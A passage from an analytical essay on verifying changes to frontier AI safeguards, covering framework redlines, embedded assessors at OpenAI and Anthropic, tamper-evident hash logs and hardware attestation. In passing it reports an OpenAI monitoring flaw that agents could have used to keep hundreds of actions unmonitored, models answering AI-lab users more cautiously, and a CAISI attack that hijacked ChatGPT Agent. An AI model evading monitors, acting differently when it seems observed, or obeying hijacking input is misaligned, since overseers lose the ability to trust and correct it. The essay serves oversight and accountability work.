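| California's SB 53 | The modified framework and a justification, published after any material modification | 30 days |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Each update, sent to the EU's AI Office, with a changelog stating how and why the framework changed | Five business days |
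| Zhu's proposal | A list of every material change to a commitment, with its direction, which readers can check against the text | Not specified |

The EU code also requires signatories to review their frameworks at least every twelve months. But a company could meet either duty with a sentence such as "we made our safeguard requirements less prescriptive to keep pace with the science". That statement includes a reason for the change and even its direction, but a hospital that relies on one particular requirement would still have to compare the two versions itself to see whether that requirement had changed.

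A redline, a marked-up copy showing every insertion and deletion, gives outsiders most of what they need to check a verdict. Anthropic has published one for five of the seven revisions to its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The redline for the move from version 3.0 to 3.1 marked all five material changes, while the two prose accounts published with it did not disclose two of them, by the strict standard. But a redline marks a corrected typo and a dropped commitment the same way, so readers also need a list that states whether each change makes a commitment stronger or weaker. Anthropic did not publish that information for two of the five changes.

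Anthropic published no redline for version 3.0, its largest revision. It published more than 14,000 words of explanation, which discussed the dropped pause commitment at length, but 58 of the 86 material changes were still silent by the strict standard. One of these removed a promise to keep a list of abilities that might need stronger safeguards.

A list of 86 changes is tedious to write, and people will argue over which changes are material. But the staff who drafted the new version already know most of what they altered, and they can write it down in far less time than every reader would need to work it out. Each entry also needs to say whether the change strengthens or weakens the safeguards, because a company acting in bad faith could hide one serious change among 85 trivial ones.

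These duties apply to frameworks. A company that retrains its biology filter changes no published text, so a redline would be blank. The nearest equivalent is a short public notice with a line for each category of harm, showing the direction of the change and whether it stayed within the tolerance. The notice would also include the change in over-refusal. For the invented filter, nine lines would show an improvement and the tenth would show a loss beyond the tolerance.

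### Testers inside the company

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports that evaluators at Anthropic would get access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams, and the right to publish. Anthropic could redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive material, but not a finding just because it was unfavourable. Sam Altman then promised "employee-like access" at OpenAI.

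Until then, outside testers at OpenAI had worked on tighter terms. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what it published. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's internal monitoring. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary that didn't indicate what OpenAI had redacted. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes, so outsiders had only OpenAI's word that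 these changes to its safeguards worked.

The agreements that OpenAI announced on 16 November go further, though they differ a good deal from one assessor to the next.

| Assessor | Task | Access | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' controls, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and approved staff | Two reports, after redactions |
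| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that existing monitors missed | Checkpoints, training records and monitoring records from that run | Findings, after redactions |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with a handful of models and selected tests | A report on released models only |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Findings as the work goes on, though the main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

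METR can set its own priorities within its agreed access, but OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope is narrower than METR proposed in October. A broader assessment of OpenAI's monitors depends on the two organizations agreeing on its scope.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce accepts no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and supplies devices and desks. OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends, and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce controls its report's conclusions, but OpenAI can ask it to redact intellectual property and other non-public information. The board's Safety and Security Committee receives the unredacted findings, and Transluce can take disputes directly to the committee. Transluce will also publish a list of what it asked for and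 what OpenAI refused.

According to thezvi, Apollo's terms bar it from publishing what it learns from conversations with employees unless it establishes the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI can withhold information on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, but agreed not to do so merely because the data look bad.

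### "Employee-like" access

Critics mostly objected that OpenAI had promised something much bigger. Transluce itself cautions that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who pointed out that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and only two seem able to talk to employees. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so an employee worried about both a safeguard and their job will probably not get in touch.

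OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers, ostensibly over how they shared information in an outside collaboration. thezvi argues that the firings, justified or not, may make the remaining staff more guarded with assessors. One of the three, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to walk back quietly. Korbak has a personal grievance, but he also has inside knowledge of how these arrangements work.

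Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that a company under investigation shouldn't be able to set different terms for each investigator. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that researchers at Nightingale also warned that the limits on access could leave Apollo unable to reach a definite finding.

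OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list. The company has a legitimate reason for caution, since an evaluator who has read its code could later work for a rival. A six-week pilot is a sensible start, but if OpenAI thought it could offer only that, Altman shouldn't have promised employee-like access two months earlier.

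A more practical gap is that none of the four is responsible for comparing a new safeguard with the one it replaces. thezvi points out that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, either. An outsider would learn about the biology filter from these reports only if the problem happened to turn up in the models the four examine.

Anthropic's pledge is broader on access and similar on redaction. To judge how it works in practice, outsiders would also need to know who chooses the evaluators, how long they stay, whom they may question, and who settles disputes over redactions. Transluce has answered most of these questions for its work at OpenAI, and Anthropic's evaluators should do the same. Anthropic has a mixed history of documenting changes. Besides its redlines, it keeps an itemised changelog for its *Frontier Compliance Framework*, a separate document that tracks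 its legal duties. But it has withdrawn the framework's three earlier versions, so nobody can check the changelog against them.

### What a clean report is worth

A report that finds no problem is reassuring only if the tester would have reported a problem. Suppose one in five approved changes actually weakens protection, and good changes always get a clean report. Let *s* be the chance that the tester both finds a weakening and can tell the public about it. The share of clean reports that cover a bad change is then

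0.2 × (1 − *s*) / [0.2 × (1 − *s*) + 0.8]

If *s* is 80%, about 5% of clean reports are wrong. If the tester finds 60% of the weakenings but the company suppresses half of those findings, *s* is 30% and about 15% of clean reports are wrong. If *s* is zero, 20% are wrong, which is what an outsider would have guessed without a report.

If the tester still can't publish the suppressed findings but can say that the company's restrictions prevented a conclusion, readers will no longer mistake those reports for clean ones, and the share of clean reports that are wrong falls to about 9%. The right to describe one's own limits, which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency", is therefore very useful even though it reveals nothing about the flaw. METR and Redwood lacked that right in the summer, at least for the redactions.

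Transluce refuses the company's fees, which raises *s* by removing one reason to be gentle, but others remain. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a deeper assessment in early 2027, and an organisation that hopes to be invited may soften some sentences without noticing. Goodfire is in a weaker position because OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion, though Goodfire reportedly declined. Its work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but outsiders should treat it as engineering help, not as a check.

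Who the assessor may interview matters as much. Suppose 10 of the 200 people on a project know about a serious flaw. An assessor who interviews 12 people chosen at random has about a 47% chance of meeting at least one of the ten, and one who interviews 60 has about a 97% chance. If the company picks the 12, nobody can calculate the chance, because it depends on how the company picks. OpenAI could fix this fairly easily by letting assessors draw some names at random from a staff list, with security exceptions that it has to explain.

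Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need people more than documents, because a million files can be as useless as none. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack, for example, had six days on site and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

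More time for testing also makes a verdict more credible, because testers may at first underestimate a flaw. In July 2025 the US government's testing centre, CAISI, found two security vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the testers at first thought that an attacker couldn't exploit them. After further work, they combined the vulnerabilities with a technique for hijacking the agent, and the resulting attack succeeded about half the time.

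But Chiodo worries that auditors who stay for a long time, with a badge, a desk and invitations to Friday drinks, will find it hard to criticise people who have become friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". The access that helps assessors find a flaw may therefore make them reluctant to publish it. A reasonable compromise is to keep the same auditing organisation in place for years but rotate its staff every few months, and to have a colleague who has never worked on site edit the report.

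The model may also respond differently to an assessor than to an ordinary customer. In August 2026 Transluce found that frontier models changed their behaviour depending on who appeared to be using them, and tended to give people from AI laboratories more cautious answers. The effects were small on average, but an assessor comparing two versions of a trained refusal should still run some of the tests through ordinary customer accounts.

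### A log that nobody can quietly rewrite

Even an excellent assessor tests only one version on one date, so outsiders also need a reliable history of what the company installed before and after. They currently depend on whatever the company chooses to leave online. Zhu found nine cases in which a developer had changed the text of a framework file at the same address or under the same version label without adding a new identifier. As a result, two people could have different documents with the same name without knowing it.

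A signed change log would prevent this. For the biology filter, each entry would hold the hashes of the filter, its threshold and the system prompt, along with the date, the decision and the name of whoever approved it. Each entry also includes the hash of the entry before it:

*h*ₖ = H(entryₖ, *h*ₖ₋₁)

Here H is the function that calculates the hash. The company signs *h*ₖ with a secret key, so that it can't later deny issuing it, and several outside organisations keep a copy. If someone edits January's entry in June, January's hash changes, and so does every later hash, because each one includes the hash before it. The latest hash then no longer matches the copies that the outside organisations hold.

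A dishonest company could show one log to its regulator and a different one to its customers, and each would look perfect by itself. The company should therefore send its latest hash to several organisations that have no reason to cover for it or for each other, perhaps a regulator, an assessor and a university. They can catch the deception by comparing the hashes they receive. Web browsers already rely on similar public logs of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. A website's owner can search these logs for certificates it never requested.

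The entries can stay secret. If the company arranges the hashes in a tree, with each hash combining the two below it, it can prove that an entry is in the log by revealing only that entry and a short chain of hashes. For a log of a million entries, the chain has about 20 hashes, because 2²⁰ is roughly a million. A regulator could then check the approval for one filter without seeing the other entries.

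Hashing doesn't hide a value that someone can guess. If the filter's threshold is a number between 0.01 and 1.00 with two decimals, an attacker can hash all 100 possibilities and see which one matches. The company should therefore append a long random number to each secret item before hashing it, and give that number only to people who are entitled to check.

A hash can't be used to recover a text the company has withdrawn, so someone outside the company also has to keep the documents. Zhu has done this for the frameworks by releasing the collected versions with their hashes. For a filter, an assessor could hold a sealed copy.

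### Proving which filter is running

The company can still run something that it never entered in the log. Hardware attestation addresses this. Some processors can sign a statement about the software they are running, using a key that the manufacturer built into the chip and the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read. Recent server processors from Intel and AMD support it, as do Nvidia's newer AI processors. For the biology filter, it would work roughly as follows.

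1. The verifier tests the frozen candidate, and the company enters its hash in the log.
2. The company loads the filter into a protected part of a server's memory. The processor calculates a hash of everything loaded there before any of it runs.
3. An outsider sends the server a random number that nobody has used before.
4. The processor signs the hash together with that number.
5. The outsider checks the signature against the manufacturer's public records, then compares the hash with the one in the log.

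The random number stops the company from replaying a good answer it recorded months earlier. But the procedure so far proves only that one server is running the approved filter. The company could keep that server just to pass the check and send its customers' requests to servers without the filter.

To close this gap, the protected software creates its own signing key, and the processor certifies both the key and the software. The filter signs a receipt for each request it examines. If a customer's answer arrives without a valid receipt, the customer knows that the request bypassed the filter or went through a different one. Few customers will check, but the company can't tell in advance which ones will.

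Apple built something similar into Private Cloud Compute, the service it announced in 2024 for running AI requests from its devices. A device sends its data only to servers that can prove they are running software Apple has entered in a public log. Apple's purpose was privacy, but a developer could use the same design for safeguards.

An attestation signature connects the running filter to a set of test results, but that connection is worth very little if the tests were poor. The biology filter that misses 9% of category 10 requests would produce just as valid a signature as the one that misses 4%. The signature also covers only what the processor measured. If the threshold is in a settings file outside the protected memory, someone can change it without affecting the hash.

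Researchers have extracted secrets from protected processors when they had physical access to them, and a developer or its cloud provider always has that access. Attestation therefore works better against a careless installation or a lone insider than against a determined company. Outsiders also have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and the developer may be one of its biggest customers.

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method that doesn't depend on the chip. The company commits to a filter by publishing its hash, then proves mathematically that a particular verdict came from that filter, without revealing how the filter works. Producing the proof takes far more computing than running the filter. A company might manage it for a sample of a small classifier's decisions, but could hardly do so for every answer from a frontier model.

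An assessor with a sealed copy of the approved filter can do a much simpler check by sending test requests through ordinary customer accounts and comparing the live verdicts with those of its copy. In the earlier sample of 100 category 10 requests, the old and new filters disagreed on 11. If the company had approved one and was running the other, 30 such requests would produce at least one disagreement about 97% of the time (1 − 0.89³⁰). The assessor needs a way to see the filter's verdict separately from the model's refusal, and the product team mustn't know which accounts belong to the assessor. The company would also have to agree in advance not to ban or report the assessor's testers for sending requests about biological weapons, without revealing their identities to the staff who run the filter.

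I would start there.

### What to show to whom

Some details of a safeguard help attackers. If the company published the 9% miss rate for category 10 with examples, people who want to make weapons would know what to ask. But companies can also use security as an excuse to hide merely embarrassing failures, and an outsider who sees a blacked-out page can't tell which reason applies. The company can resolve most of this conflict between security and openness by showing different things to different people.

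| Detail | Assessor | Everyone |
|---|---|---|
| That a safeguard changed, when and why | Yes | Yes |
| Over-refusal, before and after | Full results | Full results |
| Miss rates by category | Full results | Direction, and whether each loss was within tolerance, with an unfixed weak category left unnamed |
| Test requests and the ones that got through | Yes | No |
| The filter, its threshold and its training data | Yes | Hashes only |
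| Who tested it, who paid, what access they had and what the company refused | Yes | Yes |

Over-refusal figures can be public because an attacker learns almost nothing from them, and the scientists and patients whose requests the filter refuses have a good claim to see them. The terms of the assessment, such as who paid the tester, can also be public because they don't help an attacker.

The miss rates are harder to publish. For the invented filter, the company could announce that the candidate failed in one of ten categories, without naming the category, and that the old filter stays in place. This would show the public that the test can produce a failure, which makes the next pass more believable. If the company has already installed a filter with an unfixed weakness, even this announcement might encourage attackers to look for the weakness. The company could then reasonably wait to announce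 the failure until it has repaired the filter or restored the old one, provided there is a deadline.

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes OpenAI's principles for assessors, which include time to fix problems before the findings are published. Computer security researchers commonly give companies such a period. Without a limit, though, a company can keep postponing publication by leaving the repair unfinished. A fixed period of perhaps 90 days would be better, after which the assessor may report that a serious weakness remains unfixed, without explaining how to exploit it. The assessor should also test the repair before anyone calls the weakness fixed. That testing hadn't happened when METR and Redwood published their summary.

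Secrecy can also make a system less safe. Outsiders noticed the unauthorised line in Grok's prompt, which xAI's own staff had apparently missed, because the company had left the prompt readable. Determined attackers can learn a lot about a filter by sending it thousands of requests, so if its details are secret, criminals may learn them before honest researchers do. These are reasons to publish system prompts, policies and general designs, but they are much weaker reasons to publish a list of requests known to get through.

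Somebody also has to decide which details are too dangerous to publish, and Edwards expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". Some redactions may be necessary, since an assessor's report could contain a working method for defeating a weapons filter, so Chiodo goes too far in thinking that a company that reserves the right to redact has already lost the argument on safety. But the company shouldn't make the final decision. For each redaction, the assessor could publish one sentence stating what kind of information is missing and whether it would change the conclusion. If the company objects even to that sentence, someone with no financial stake in the company should read the full version and settle the dispute. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will have Transluce's unredacted findings and could do this, although it belongs to a foundation that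 owns about a quarter of the company. A regulator with security-cleared staff would be a better choice, once one exists that can retain them.
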